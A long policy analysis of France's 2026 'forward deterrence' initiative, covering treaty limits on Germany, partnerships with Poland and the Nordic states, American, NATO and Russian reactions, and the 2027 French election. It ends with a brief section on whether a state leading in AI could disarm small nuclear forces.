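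That reach worries Davis and Erästö. They argue that France's nuclear doctrine has no place for a gradual exchange, so France is trying to move escalation control to the conventional level and give the job to allies. They point to an October 2025 report from the Fondation pour la recherche stratégique, a French research institute, which described Ukraine's attacks on Russian bomber bases and nuclear early-warning radars as offering "interesting opportunities" for Europeans. Russia did not respond to those attacks with nuclear weapons. Davis and Erästö warn that it might react very differently to similar strikes by a nuclear-armed alliance, and might even use nuclear weapons first if it thought a larger attack was coming.

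Neither the March declaration nor the July conclusions specify targets for German missiles, and Davis and Erästö accept that France may not intend to have allies attack nuclear targets. A German promise not to attack such targets would be only partly reassuring, because a missile that can hit an airfield can also hit a radar. But Germany would face the same problem with any long-range missile it bought, with or without French cooperation. The risk seems a good reason to plan targets carefully with France, but not a strong reason to forgo such missiles.

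The German chancellor would decide whether to fire the country's missiles, and those decisions could determine whether a war reached the point where a French president considered using nuclear weapons. Germany would therefore have a good deal of influence over escalation, despite having no vote on nuclear use.

### What the treaties allow

Two treaties limit what Germany can do. Under Article I of the Non-Proliferation Treaty, France may not transfer nuclear weapons, or control over them, to anyone, directly or indirectly. Under Article II, Germany may not receive such a transfer, make or otherwise acquire nuclear weapons, or seek or receive help in making them. In the 1990 Two Plus Four Treaty, which prepared German reunification, the two German states also renounced making, possessing or controlling nuclear weapons. The other signatories were France, Britain, the United States and the Soviet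 Union.

A German vote on using French weapons could give Germany a share of control, which both treaties forbid. Germany can be consulted in a steering group as long as the French president remains free to ignore its advice. Neither treaty expressly mentions paying for another country's warheads. A lawyer could argue that paying for warheads is not alone enough to count as making them, but the German government would find that awkward to defend because it has promised never to make nuclear weapons.

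The legal argument for hosting French aircraft is that the Non-Proliferation Treaty bans transferring nuclear weapons but does not mention stationing them. If French crews fly the Rafales on the French president's orders, Germany receives neither weapons nor control over them, even if the aircraft bring their warheads. On this point, the French plan is easier to defend than NATO nuclear sharing.

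Opponents of nuclear sharing reject some of this reasoning. Russia has long called the NATO arrangement a breach of the Non-Proliferation Treaty, though it has weakened its case by stationing nuclear weapons in Belarus. Supporters of the 2017 Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons want to end hosting altogether. That treaty bans its members from letting other countries station nuclear weapons on their territory, but neither Germany nor France has joined it. Davis and Erästö object more broadly that using nuclear weapons would almost certainly violate humanitarian law because the weapons cannot distinguish soldiers from civilians. That objection would apply to French nuclear weapons wherever France keeps them.

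The Two Plus Four Treaty sets a more practical limit, because it bars foreign forces, nuclear weapons and their delivery systems from being stationed or deployed in Berlin and the former East Germany. The Rafales could go to Nörvenich, which is in the west. The air base at Laage, near Rostock, would bring them closer to Russia but lies inside the restricted area. An agreed minute to the treaty lets the German government decide what "deployed" means, provided it does so reasonably and considers the other signatories' security, so a brief visit might be allowed. Sending nuclear aircraft to Laage in a crisis would be much harder to justify, and Russia, which succeeded the Soviet Union as a party to the treaty, could object.

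In March Macron and Merz promised to comply with international law, including the Non-Proliferation Treaty. They did not mention the 1990 treaty, although it would affect which German airfields French aircraft could disperse to.

### American bombs and German politics

Germany has kept its role in NATO nuclear sharing. In October 2026 it sent three Tornado fighters to Italy for Steadfast Noon, the alliance's annual nuclear exercise, according to Rhein-Zeitung's *Deutschland schickt Tornados zu Atomwaffenübung der Nato* (2026). The government ordered 35 American F-35As in 2022 to replace the Tornados in this role. Germany has a larger role in nuclear sharing with the Americans than in the French plan, and buying the F-35As gives it a reason to keep that role for decades.

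Merz's Christian Democrats have pushed hardest for the French talks. They govern with the Social Democrats, and the two parties' 2025 coalition agreement commits Germany to NATO nuclear sharing. Both can therefore support French cooperation more easily as an addition to the American guarantee than as a replacement for it. The Left party wants the American bombs removed from Germany and wants the country to join the 2017 treaty banning nuclear weapons. The far-right Alternative for Germany, the largest opposition party, would be unlikely to support German missiles that could reach Moscow, because it wants better relations with Russia and opposed an American plan to station long-range missiles in Germany.

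De Weck and colleagues cite a poll in which 73 per cent of Europeans believed that the continent must ensure its own defence. But people can believe this and still oppose French nuclear aircraft at a German base, so the poll is weak evidence of how Germans would react if Rafales arrived during a crisis. The Center for Security Studies' *Europe's Changing Nuclear Landscape* (2026) argues that forward deterrence needs foundations strong enough to survive political change. So far the German part rests on joint statements, which a later chancellor could drop without needing parliament to repeal a law.

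### Matlé's missing plan

The security analyst Aylin Matlé agrees that German participation in a French nuclear exercise would be politically important. But in RUSI's *Europe Started Talking Nuclear Deterrence. Still Missing*, a commentary from September 2026, she argues that European governments still have no shared understanding of how they would respond to Russia. Most see Russia as the main danger, but they differ on how urgently to act and by what means. Poland wants forces on its own territory, while Germany wants to keep relying mainly on the United States through nuclear sharing. Matlé does not think these preferences contradict each other, but she objects that nobody has explained how the French and NATO arrangements would work together in practice.

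Germany would be especially exposed to conflicts between French and NATO nuclear operations because it takes part in both. In a crisis, France might want to send Rafales to Nörvenich while NATO was preparing German aircraft to carry American bombs. The two operations might need the same tankers, escorts and air defences, and they could send conflicting signals. If the American president wanted to avoid visible nuclear activity while the French president wanted to disperse his forces, the German chancellor would have to decide whether to let the Rafales land. Refusing would expose a split with France, but agreeing could anger the United States.

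Neither the French nor the German government seems to have replied to Matlé in public. Their July conclusions are a partial answer, since the steering group is supposed to work out how conventional forces support nuclear deterrence. But its consultations are confidential, so it could produce a joint plan without other allies knowing. Even a good Franco-German plan would not determine what Poland or Britain would do.

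Matlé suggests starting with existing institutions, particularly NATO's Nuclear Planning Group. German officials sit in both that group and the Franco-German one, so they could identify clashes between French and NATO plans if France and the United States let them share enough of what they learned.

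## Poland and the Nordic countries in 2026

Poland, Sweden and Denmark were among the eight countries that had agreed to talks with France when Macron announced forward deterrence in March 2026. Norway joined in May 2026 and Finland in September, according to Nasz Dziennik's *Współpraca w kwestii odstraszania nuklearnego* (2026). Poland, Norway and Finland all border Russia, so they have more reason than Germany to ask what French aircraft could do for them in the first days of a war. Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania also border Russia, but none had joined by early December.

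### Poland's requests to Paris and Washington

In March 2025 Polish leaders looked to both France and the United States for nuclear protection. On 7 March, two days after Macron's televised offer, Tusk told parliament that his government was talking seriously to France about its nuclear umbrella. He added that Poland should seek the most modern capabilities, including some connected with nuclear weapons, which could have meant anything from hosting allied weapons to building Polish ones. Within a week Andrzej Duda, then Poland's president, asked the United States in a Financial Times interview to move nuclear weapons to Poland.

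The division outlasted Duda, who left office in August 2025. His successor, Karol Nawrocki, is close to Trump and the right-wing opposition and regularly clashes with Tusk's government. In February 2026 Nawrocki said he strongly supported Poland "joining a nuclear project". He did not specify whether he meant NATO nuclear sharing or a Polish weapon, according to Polskie Radio's *Poland 'should begin work' on nuclear defences, president says* (2026). He was unsure whether the United States would consent but wanted preparations to begin anyway, according to Jamestown Foundation's *Poland Considers Developing Nuclear Program*.

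Nawrocki has not ruled out hosting French nuclear weapons, but his office would prefer American ones. NTD's *Poland Open to Hosting French Nuclear Arms on Its Soil, President Says* reports that he called the matter "a very complex question" in an interview with French media. On 2 March 2026, the day of the Île Longue speech, Tusk announced that Poland was in talks with France about forward deterrence. Nawrocki's chief foreign policy aide, Marcin Przydacz, complained that the government had not told the president about the talks and suggested that nuclear sharing with the United States would be better, according to Notes from Poland's *Polish president's office casts doubt on joining French nuclear deterrent programme* (2026).

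The president's office has also questioned whether the French arsenal is large enough to protect Poland (New Eastern Europe, 2026). Macron's increase will probably not settle that doubt. PISM's *France Seeks to Strengthen Nuclear Deterrence in Europe* (2026) predicts several dozen extra warheads, which would leave France with less than a tenth of Russia's stockpile.

### What Poland and France have agreed

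Tusk and Macron signed a treaty of friendship and enhanced cooperation in Nancy on 9 May 2025. It includes mutual security guarantees and gives Poland a close relationship with France that only Germany had before. Tusk had said beforehand that the treaty could allow France to extend its nuclear umbrella to Poland, but the text does not explicitly mention this. Poland and France had already promised to defend each other as NATO members, so the main practical addition was a calendar of meetings, including a yearly summit between the Polish prime minister and the French president.

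Poland and France held their first intergovernmental summit in Gdańsk on 20 April 2026. PISM's *First Polish-French Intergovernmental Summit in Gdansk* (2026) lists the military results. The two governments adopted a plan for joint activities by their armed forces from 2026 to 2028. According to their declaration, Poland was taking part in the French exercise ORION for the first time in 2026, and French forces would return to the Polish exercise DRAGON in 2027. Both exercises are conventional. The defence ministers also signed a declaration on satellite communications, and a Polish company agreed to develop communications systems with Thales and Airbus.

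Macron and Tusk declared only that they intended to set up a high-level dialogue on nuclear deterrence. Macron promised "concrete, tangible actions", including joint military exercises, but gave no details. Tusk joked that he would not want Rafales flying over Poland with nuclear bombs and told Macron he knew France had no such plans, according to Notes from Poland's *Macron hails historic level of Polish-French relations following Tusk visit* (2026). Tusk said further nuclear talks would stay "discreet". Yet the Polish government's *Poland and France seal historic partnership in Gdańsk* quotes him calling the cooperation, including its nuclear part, "a partnership with no limits whatsoever".

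The dialogue became a steering group, which first met in Paris on 10 July. According to the Polish foreign ministry's brief account, *First meeting of Polish-French Steering Group for Nuclear Cooperation* (gov.pl, 2026), the delegations discussed Europe's security and outlined the scope of further talks. The ministry did not mention any exercise or deployment of French nuclear-capable aircraft, and no exercise or deployment in Poland seems to have been publicly reported by early December. Poland therefore had the meetings France offers all its partners, but not yet the visible military presence it has most reason to want.

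### Why Poland wants forces on its soil

PISM supports that presence because it thinks France might launch a limited nuclear strike to defend an ally, especially if Russia had attacked French forces, though it does not expect France to launch a massive one. By that reasoning, a few Rafales would do more to deter an attack on Poland from a Polish airfield than from Saint-Dizier. In its analysis of the Northwood Declaration, PISM had already asked for French nuclear-capable aircraft to visit NATO's eastern flank more often. After the Île Longue speech, it proposed that French nuclear forces hold exercises in Polish airspace.

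Tusk's joke about nuclear bombs over Poland does not rule out such exercises. France does not fly nuclear weapons in peacetime, so the Rafales would not carry them. The joke may have reassured Polish voters without hindering the plan. But if a crisis led France to send nuclear-armed aircraft, Tusk would have to explain why he now welcomed weapons he had said he did not want.

Poland also has reason to distrust a promise that depends on one person's judgement. The French president alone would decide whether an attack on Poland threatened France's vital interests, and PISM doubts whether Macron's successor will want to continue the plan after the April 2027 election. An American president would have the same sole authority over bombs stored in Poland, but the bombs would be there every day. To abandon Poland, an American president would have to remove them or visibly refuse to use them, while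 a French president could weaken forward deterrence by never sending the aircraft.

Macron gave eastern governments another reason for caution by linking his plan to a new European security order, which he wants to discuss with Russia before the United States and China. ICDS's *Macron adds European flavour to French deterrence* (2026) warns that this may make it harder for him to win over the eastern members of NATO and the European Union. A Polish government that joined French exercises to deter Russia would not want its participation to strengthen France's position in talks about Poland's future.

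Poland also has to avoid giving Washington a reason to leave. PISM regards the American arsenal as by far the greatest nuclear threat to Russia, and no agreement with France could quickly replace it. In Gdańsk, Tusk said that he and Macron were determined to keep relations with the United States as close as possible, while having "no illusions" about how much the world had changed. Poland is therefore trying to add French protection without appearing to give up on American protection, which may be one reason for Tusk's discretion. Nawrocki's preference for American bombs avoids this problem but makes Poland more dependent on the United States, whose reliability is in doubt.

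The disagreement between the two men could matter in a crisis. In September 2025, after Russian drones entered Polish airspace, Nawrocki signed a consent for allied forces to reinforce Poland. If a deployment of Rafales needed the same signature, a president who doubted the French plan could delay it for days. New Eastern Europe argues that the Nancy treaty will be strategically significant only if Poland's commitment survives changes of government, and that this condition has not yet been fully met.

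### The French–Swedish exercise

Sweden joined NATO only in March 2024, after two centuries outside military alliances, but it has moved faster than Poland in its talks with France. Its steering group with France met in Paris on 23 April 2026, eleven weeks before Poland's group did, and agreed on a roadmap, according to Nordic Defence Sector's *Sweden and France in nuclear weapons meeting*.

From 16 to 18 November, Rafales and a tanker from France's Strategic Air Forces flew with Swedish Gripen fighters in northern Sweden. The Swedish Armed Forces' press release *Excalibur*, named after the exercise, describes it as the first the two countries had held together under forward deterrence. The stated aim was to help the two air forces work together. The exercise did not involve nuclear weapons, and the Swedish military said it was not directed at any country.

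Excalibur seems to have been more like the July refuelling practice with Germany than like Rummy, the simulated nuclear strike that RAF fighters joined in October. The Swedish military did not mention a simulated strike, so Excalibur is better evidence that French strategic aircraft can operate from Sweden than that Swedish pilots have a role in a French nuclear raid. The Swedish defence minister, Pål Jonson, also described it in general terms, as "a concrete contribution to NATO's collective strength", in Nordic Defence Sector's *First deterrence exercise with France* (2026).

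The location of the flights was more suggestive than the flights themselves. Murmansk, in the region where Russia bases many of its missile submarines, is about 2,700 kilometres from Saint-Dizier but only about 600 kilometres from Luleå, the main air base in northern Sweden. The French nuclear cruise missile has a range of roughly 600 kilometres. Russian planners would notice this, but they would also know that Luleå is within easy reach of Russian missiles, so French aircraft there would need good warning and air defences to survive the start of a war.

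### Finland, Norway and Denmark

Finland joined in September. The Jerusalem Post's *France works with European nations to increase strength as nuclear deterrent*, summarising an October 2026 Wall Street Journal report, quotes Finland's president, Alexander Stubb, as saying that the country had no plans to put nuclear weapons on its soil in peacetime, but did have plans for "creating a strategic dilemma" for Russia.

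He probably meant that dispersal would force Russia to watch Finnish airfields too, and that Russia could not attack them without bringing Finland into the war. Finland and Sweden both train their pilots to fly from stretches of road, so they could offer more places to hide aircraft than a list of air bases suggests, provided that Rafales and their ground crews could use those roads.

Stubb also said that Finland had joined to get information and be involved, and that nobody knew where the process would end. He expected it to take 10 to 15 years. France elects a president every five years, so the plan would have to survive two or three more presidential terms. His estimate is believable because the long-range missiles and early-warning systems meant to support the aircraft are still at an early stage. On that timeline, forward deterrence could do little to fill a gap if the American guarantee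 failed in 2027 or 2028.

Norway has been more cautious in public. Its foreign minister, Espen Barth Eide, said the plan supplemented the existing US nuclear guarantees and was not meant to replace anything. Norway has good reason to protect those guarantees. It helps NATO track the Russian submarines that sail from the Kola Peninsula, and it does much of this work with the United States.

Denmark accepted Macron's invitation in March, during an election campaign. On 3 December its prime minister, Mette Frederiksen, signed a letter of intent in Paris, a day after the Dutch prime minister signed a similar declaration. Frederiksen said that joint training and exercises would begin in early 2027 but did not say which Danish units would take part, according to Jyllands-Posten's *Danmark underskriver aftale med Frankrig om atomafskrækkelse* (2026). She also expected better access to French intelligence.

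*Denmark Seeks a Nuclear Deal With France* (Teige 2026) reports that each joint activity with France will need a separate Danish decision, with parliament involved where appropriate. Possible activities include Danish participation in French strategic exercises, shared threat assessments, and work on air surveillance and early warning. Deciding on each activity separately protects Danish sovereignty, but it also means that France cannot plan on Danish help in a crisis until Copenhagen has agreed to it.

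Denmark has a particular reason to want a second protector, because Trump has repeatedly said that he intends to take over Greenland. Yet its joint statement with France, published by the Danish prime minister's office (Statsministeriet) as *Fælleserklæring om dansk-fransk samarbejde om nuklear afskrækkelse*, describes European security as relying on American extended deterrence as well as on the French and British forces. Since even Denmark endorsed that description, other partners are unlikely to treat the French plan as a replacement for American deterrence any time soon.

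### What counts as peacetime

The Nordic countries have long kept nuclear weapons off their soil in peacetime. Norway and Denmark adopted this policy in the late 1950s, soon after they joined NATO's early debates about American weapons in Europe. The Danish–French statement leaves Denmark's policy unchanged, and Frederiksen stressed that the agreement would not bring nuclear weapons to Danish soil. When Sweden joined NATO, its government said it saw no need for nuclear weapons on Swedish soil in peacetime.

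Finland's law was stricter and banned bringing in nuclear weapons at any time, even in war. By July 2026 President Stubb had signed amendments that allow their import, transit and storage, according to RBC-Ukraine's *Poland and France launch nuclear umbrella talks*. The stated purpose was to fit Finland into NATO's defence system, so the change would also help American operations. Without the change, however, a Rafale carrying its nuclear missile could not legally have landed in Finland, and Finland would have had much less to offer France when it joined the plan two months later.

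These rules do not interfere with exercises such as Excalibur, since France does not send nuclear weapons to them, and they do not prevent a deployment once a war has begun. The difficulty is that France would want to disperse its aircraft before Russian missiles hit its bases, when a Danish or Norwegian government might still consider the country at peace. If the government let armed Rafales land then, opponents could accuse it of breaking a policy that voters had supported for decades, but if it waited for the first missile, the aircraft might arrive too late to be safe.

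A host government could agree with France beforehand which warning signs would mark the end of peacetime, much as France and Britain need to agree on alert levels. The steering groups are a sensible place for that discussion. A public definition would be less useful, because Russia could build up its forces while staying just short of the limit.

### Separate talks with every partner

The table compares what the five countries give and get, based on what their governments had made public by early December 2026. A dash means there seems to have been no announcement.

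| | What it gives | What it gets | Nuclear weapons on its soil |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poland | conventional forces and a part in long-range missile projects | steering group and joint conventional exercises | president's office favours American bombs |
| Sweden | Gripen fighters and a place to exercise | steering group, roadmap and a first exercise with French strategic aircraft | no need seen in peacetime |
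| Finland | – | information and involvement in French plans | now legal, but none planned in peacetime |
| Norway | – | a supplement to American protection | none in peacetime |
| Denmark | forces for exercises from early 2027 | steering group and better access to intelligence | none in peacetime |

Poland's missile work consists of its participation in ELSA, which, according to OSW's *Sovereign, yet forward-oriented towards Europe*, also includes Italy. France gives its partners no guarantees and does not ask them to pay for warheads, which helps explain why the list of partners grew from eight countries to ten within seven months. For the same reasons, the number of partners is a poor measure of how much protection any of them has gained.

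France negotiates with each of these countries separately. Senior defence officials told the Wall Street Journal that the partners are in constant contact to compare what the French have told them. The public texts are similar. The Swedish and Danish statements share a line about a stronger, safer and better-defended Europe, and the Danish and Dutch ones both describe the cooperation as a complement to NATO's nuclear mission. France seems to be working from a common template, so any differences in what it has agreed with each partner would be in the confidential roadmaps.

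Separate talks let France move quickly with Sweden without waiting for Poland's president and prime minister to agree, and offer Denmark exercises without reopening the question of nuclear weapons on Danish soil. They also avoid creating a council of partners that might later ask for a collective say over French nuclear weapons.

Holding the French talks separately mostly disadvantages the partners. In NATO's Nuclear Planning Group, Polish and Norwegian ministers hear the same American briefing and can question it in front of each other. In the French talks, each government has to judge on its own whether the answers it received were complete. If France told each of its nine partners without nuclear weapons that it might send them four Rafales in a crisis, sending aircraft to all of them at once would take 36 of its 40 land-based nuclear aircraft and leave four for its own bases. Each offer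 would look reasonable on its own, so the partners would discover the problem only by comparing what France had told them.

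## Reactions in Washington, NATO and Moscow, and the French election of 2027

France and its partners all describe forward deterrence as an addition to the American guarantee. But most of the partners would probably not have joined if they had not doubted that guarantee, so the plan may also be a way to prepare for the guarantee's end. The Trump administration has not objected. Throughout 2026 its officials have said that American nuclear weapons will keep protecting Europe, while the Pentagon has reduced the conventional forces it offers NATO.

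### American promises and American cuts

Elbridge Colby, the Pentagon's policy chief, told NATO defence ministers in February 2026 that the United States would "continue to provide the U.S. extended nuclear deterrent". He promised conventional forces only "in a more limited and focused fashion", according to Stars and Stripes (2026). Two days later in Munich, AFP reported, he said Washington was open to a greater European contribution to NATO's deterrent, but that the discussions had to be "very sober" because more countries might seek nuclear weapons. In early March he called "a greater European complexion to NATO nuclear deterrence" reasonable. Höller (2026), in *France, Germany create panel to advance shared nuclear deterrence plans*, interprets this as tacit American backing for the Franco-German talks. But Colby was endorsing a larger European role within NATO, and France keeps its nuclear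 forces out of NATO's planning.

NATO's secretary general, Mark Rutte, said in Munich that nobody in Europe wanted to replace the American nuclear umbrella and that everybody recognised it as "the ultimate guarantor".

The United States has not announced any reduction in its nuclear bombs in Europe, and it may add new host countries. In June the Financial Times reported that American officials were open to basing nuclear-capable aircraft in more European countries, though an agreement was "not imminent", according to The Jerusalem Post. Poland and the Baltic states were interested. Lithuania's defence minister, Robertas Kaunas, confirmed the talks and said his country was "certainly not standing on the sidelines", PBS News reported. On 18 June NATO's Nuclear Planning Group issued its first public statement since 2007, in which the allies agreed to modernise the alliance's nuclear forces and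 strengthen its planning. American nuclear weapons returned to Lakenheath in eastern England in July 2025, for the first time since at least 2008, according to media reports cited in *Nuclear deterrence in Europe and the French 'forward deterrence' initiative* (Clapp, 2026), a briefing for the European Parliament.

On the same day as the group's statement, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced a six-month review of American forces in Europe. He also said the United States would pay less into NATO if allies missed their spending targets (Flatoff, *U.S. Plans Review of Force Posture in Europe*, 2026). Colby later told allies that the review would help Europeans take the lead in their own defence (Reuters, *Pentagon policy chief tells NATO allies U.S. wants European-led defense of continent*, 2026).

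The United States has about 80,000 troops in Europe. In September NBC reported that the Pentagon was considering withdrawing 25,000 to 40,000 of them, but by mid-November people familiar with the matter expected a cut of about 5,000, according to The Straits Times' *Pentagon eyes smaller troop cuts across Europe in reversal* (2026). That would leave about 75,000, close to Congress's minimum of 76,000. Großwald's *Pentagon Options Would Withdraw 25,000 to 40,000 US Troops From Europe* (2026) notes that this minimum applied only to funds for the fiscal year that ended on 30 September. In late November the Pentagon said the review was continuing, and European officials said it was running late, as Cook reported in *'European Hunger Games'* (2026).

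Dolzikova argues in RUSI's *NATO 3.0* that the United States cannot cut its conventional forces without affecting the nuclear guarantee. She worries more about the loss of weapons than of troops, since even a small force would draw the United States into a war. In May the Pentagon cancelled the deployment of a long-range missile battalion to Germany. It later told allies that it would assign fewer bombers, tankers, surveillance aircraft and submarines to NATO. If NATO lacks these, she writes, Russia may believe that Europe would have to choose between fighting a losing war of attrition and using British or French strategic nuclear weapons.

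Her argument is persuasive because it depends on what NATO could do in the first weeks of a war, before any president had to consider a nuclear strike. It also explains how American officials can sincerely say their nuclear commitment hasn't changed while Russian leaders believe in it less.

Other American actions have raised doubts about the administration's will to defend Europe. In a February speech that dealt with protecting allies, Thomas DiNanno, the State Department's senior arms control official, mentioned China 21 times and never mentioned Europe, by Dolzikova's count. *Pentagon tells Europeans to cool their rhetoric on Russia, sources say* (Slodkowski, Slattery and Sytas, 2026) reports that Pentagon officials asked several NATO countries in October to tone down their statements about the Russian threat.

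### Stokes's warnings and the French reply

Jim Stokes, who was NATO's director of nuclear policy in 2025, argues in *The Archipelago and the Umbrella* (2026) that forward deterrence can strengthen European security only if France coordinates it carefully with its allies. He warns of confused signals to Russia, friction over bases and greater anxiety about the American nuclear umbrella.

If France sent Rafales to Sweden in a crisis while the American president saw no need for a nuclear alert, Russian leaders might take the French move for a bluff, a concern Stokes raises. They might instead think a nuclear operation was beginning and attack the airfields. Stokes notes that host countries would become targets.

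Friction over bases could arise because NATO's own nuclear-capable aircraft might need to disperse to the same airfields at the same time as French aircraft.

If European governments prepare too visibly for life without American protection, voters may start to fear that this protection is ending. This may be one reason Rutte and the partner governments have said so often that they are not seeking a replacement for it.

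French officials reply that they have kept Washington informed. The French analyst Marcuz (2026) writes in *How France's new nuclear doctrine strengthens NATO* that Macron's government told the United States and NATO about the plan before the Île Longue speech. Marcuz also responds to the worry about competition for bases and aircraft, arguing that a French nuclear raid needs only about 20 combat aircraft, a few tankers and an early-warning aircraft. French crews would fire missiles from several hundred kilometres away, while NATO's pilots need far more support because they must fly close to the target to drop their bombs. Allied attacks on Russian air defences would help both forces.

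He also expects the two forces to act at different times, with NATO probably going first, because NATO can respond to a limited attack in stages while France would use nuclear weapons only at the most extreme point of a war. But he accepts that the two could escalate in parallel, and he proposes that France, Britain and the United States extend their existing three-way nuclear talks to military operations. Like Stokes, he thinks the plan will work well only with more coordination than France has yet agreed to.

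### A supplement that could become a fallback

If NATO would respond first, the French plan relies on NATO having the means to respond. The Center for Security Studies at ETH Zurich argues more broadly that forward deterrence depends on NATO's nuclear arrangements continuing and offers no concrete alternative if they collapse. It adds that many allies would hesitate to work openly with France without American support. Most of the partners also gained their experience of nuclear operations in NATO exercises.

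In *Macron's Nuclear Gamble* (War on the Rocks, 2026), Jaques-Apke and Wojtowicz call the plan insurance. They agree that it does not replace the American nuclear umbrella, but say that if American protection ended, "Europe will not be starting from scratch". Partner governments could already have secure communications with Paris and some practice in receiving French aircraft.

French officials encourage this reading when they explain why France's promise is credible. Macron's adviser Chatel said at the Warsaw Security Conference that France, unlike the United States, shares the same geography as its neighbours, according to The Jerusalem Post. It is hard to argue that France has more reason than the United States to fight for Europe without also suggesting that France could take over the American role.

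French policy looks more like a supplement to American protection. If France expected the Americans to leave soon, it would probably be designing a low-yield weapon, negotiating permanent bases or trying to create a common planning body, but it has announced none of these. Clapp warns that if the United States withdrew its bombs, a country such as Germany could end up with less access to nuclear protection rather than more independence. Forward deterrence would make that loss easier to absorb but, in its present form, could not make up for it.

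### What Russia has said and done

Russian officials have objected more to nuclear weapons near their borders than to the French plan itself. On 3 June Dmitry Peskov, the Kremlin's spokesman, said that Finland would become a threat if it placed nuclear weapons on its territory, and that Russia would take "appropriate measures". The Finnish parliament still lifted the country's ban two weeks later, and Finland joined the French plan in September.

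Russia held a series of "surprise" strategic exercises in the spring of 2026, the action it has linked most directly to the French plan. Alexander Grushko, a deputy foreign minister, said that the exercises addressed France's new doctrine, according to Marcuz. However, Russia holds strategic exercises regularly, so a diplomat can describe one as a response to France without Russia having done anything extra.

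Marcuz thinks the plan will force Russia to spread its best air defences more thinly, because the partner countries nearly quadruple the area from which French nuclear aircraft can operate. Moving air-defence units north to face Sweden and Finland would be better evidence that Russian planners take the plan seriously, though it might instead be a response to those countries joining NATO.

Russia's stationing of nuclear weapons in Belarus began in 2023, so it cannot be a reaction to Macron's speech.

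### A Chinese commentary

China has its own reason to watch the plan, since the French armed forces minister linked the larger arsenal partly to closer ties between China, Russia and North Korea. In September a researcher at the China Institute of International Studies criticised the plan in *How will France's nuclear expansion reshape Europe's security landscape?* (2026), published by China Military Online. The article carries a disclaimer that it does not necessarily reflect the site's views, so it is not a statement of Chinese policy.

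The researcher, Wang Meng, writes that France wants to end Europe's security dependence on the United States, an aim that Macron and his partners deny. One of the article's headings warns that forward deterrence could spiral out of control, but the text beneath it mostly describes the plan's weaknesses, including France's small arsenal and the partners' different views of the Russian threat. It does not explain how a plan with those weaknesses would get out of control.

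### What the French opposition objects to

France elects a new president in the spring of 2027, and the constitution bars Macron from a third consecutive term. In October 2026 The Jerusalem Post, summarising a Wall Street Journal report, described Marine Le Pen of the far-right National Rally as leading the polls. A poll lead six months before a two-round election is a weak predictor of the result, and Le Pen lost the 2017 and 2022 run-offs to Macron. But a Le Pen victory is a serious enough possibility for allies to plan for it.

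Le Pen wrote in May 2026 that "sharing deterrence means abolishing it". She and Jordan Bardella, her party's president, have also condemned the plan as "a dispersion of our nuclear means across European territory". Only the second objection fits Macron's proposal, because he wants to disperse the aircraft but has ruled out sharing control of the weapons.

A National Rally president could therefore keep much of the policy. The party wants a strong and independent French arsenal, so it would have little reason to cancel the new warheads, and talks with allies do not reduce French sovereignty. Sending Rafales to Poland or Sweden would be much harder to reconcile with what the party's leaders have said. Without those deployments, forward deterrence would lose most of its military value.

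La France Insoumise, the radical-left party founded by Jean-Luc Mélenchon, also opposes integrating French nuclear forces more deeply into Europe's defence, according to Majcin, an analyst at the European Policy Centre. If its candidate faced the National Rally's in the run-off, both candidates would oppose the plan. A centrist president would have less reason to drop it.

The Wall Street Journal reports that French officials designed the plan to be acceptable across the political spectrum, including to Le Pen's party. Fried observes that Macron's speech served the same purpose by presenting the nuclear force as a legacy that every president since 1959 has had to preserve. The president's sole control and the lack of a formal guarantee may help the plan survive in France, but these terms also reassure allies least and make it easy for a new president to let the plan lapse without breaking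 a promise.

### What a new president could undo

The table sets out how a president who disliked the plan could reverse each part of it.

| Part of the plan | How to reverse it | What would make this harder |
|---|---|---|
| Aircraft on allied airfields | never send them | very little |
| Allied forces in French exercises | stop inviting them | a regular programme that allies would miss |
| Steering groups | stop holding meetings | the objections of ten partner governments |
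| Extra warheads | stop production | money already spent and support for a strong arsenal |
| Secrecy about the stockpile | publish the total | very little |

Jaques-Apke and Wojtowicz want Macron to entrench the plan through regular ministerial meetings, joint exercises and treaty commitments. If more governments take part, a successor who abandoned the plan would have to explain the decision to more of them. France has also been talking to the Czech Republic. But they fear that the next president could inherit a plan that has mostly not been put into practice. Macron had only about 14 months between his speech and the end of his term.

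Soon after he returned to power in 1958, Charles de Gaulle ended a project, proposed by Guy Mollet's government, to develop nuclear weapons with Italy and West Germany. He wanted an independent French force. The precedent is a useful warning that Macron's successor could end his project too, though Macron is asking that successor to accept much less than joint weapons development. His partners do not even have a vote on the use of French weapons.

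A treaty would be harder to abandon than a joint declaration. It could oblige France to prepare for a deployment with its partners, for example by consulting them every year or inviting them to a certain number of exercises. But requiring a president to send nuclear aircraft in a crisis would take away some of the sole control that Macron has promised to preserve, so even the strongest treaty France would accept could not guarantee a deployment.

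Jaques-Apke and Wojtowicz think the worst outcome would be a plan "too developed to ignore but too fragile to trust". A Polish government might, for example, spend money preparing airfields for Rafales and put less effort into obtaining American protection, only to learn in 2027 that the Rafales would not come. Poland's simultaneous talks with Washington reduce that risk.

### The same question in Britain

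Britain does not have to hold a general election until August 2029, though its governing party can replace the prime minister sooner. The Northwood Declaration is not a treaty, so a prime minister could stop coordinating nuclear forces with France by letting the Steering Group lapse. Joint warhead research would be harder to end, because the Lancaster House treaties commit both countries to it.

A British break with France would matter less to most allies than a reversal in Paris, because Britain's protection of them does not depend on the declaration. As prime minister, Keir Starmer said in February 2026 that the British deterrent already protected NATO's other members. Nigel Farage's nationalist party, Reform UK, led most British polls in 2025. A Reform government could lose interest in working with France and still keep Trident and the commitment to NATO.

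The British force is more exposed to political change in the United States. Clapp notes that Britain needs American components for its warheads and American maintenance for its missiles, so a hostile American president could gradually weaken the force even if every British government wanted to keep it.

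## The argument that a leader in AI could disarm a small nuclear power, 2025–26

Doubts about British and French nuclear protection have mostly concerned whether a prime minister or president would use the weapons to defend an ally. Since March 2025, some writers on artificial intelligence have also questioned whether the weapons would survive an attack and reach their targets. They are concerned about an AI leader, a state so far ahead in AI that its military research and production outpace all rivals. If such a state could destroy a small nuclear force, or intercept the missiles that escaped, it would have little to fear from that force, however willing a president or prime minister was to use it.

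In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) describe two levels of advantage that AI might give a state. A state with "subnuclear dominance" could overpower rivals with cyberweapons and drones but would still have to fear their nuclear weapons. A state with a "strategic monopoly" would not have to fear those weapons either. They suggest AI could create such a monopoly by making the ocean transparent enough to reveal submarines, finding every mobile missile launcher, or producing a missile defence that stopped all retaliation. They give these possibilities a single paragraph and do not explain how anyone would build the systems. They also claim more broadly that superintelligence, meaning AI vastly better than people at nearly all mental work, would speed up every kind of military research at once.

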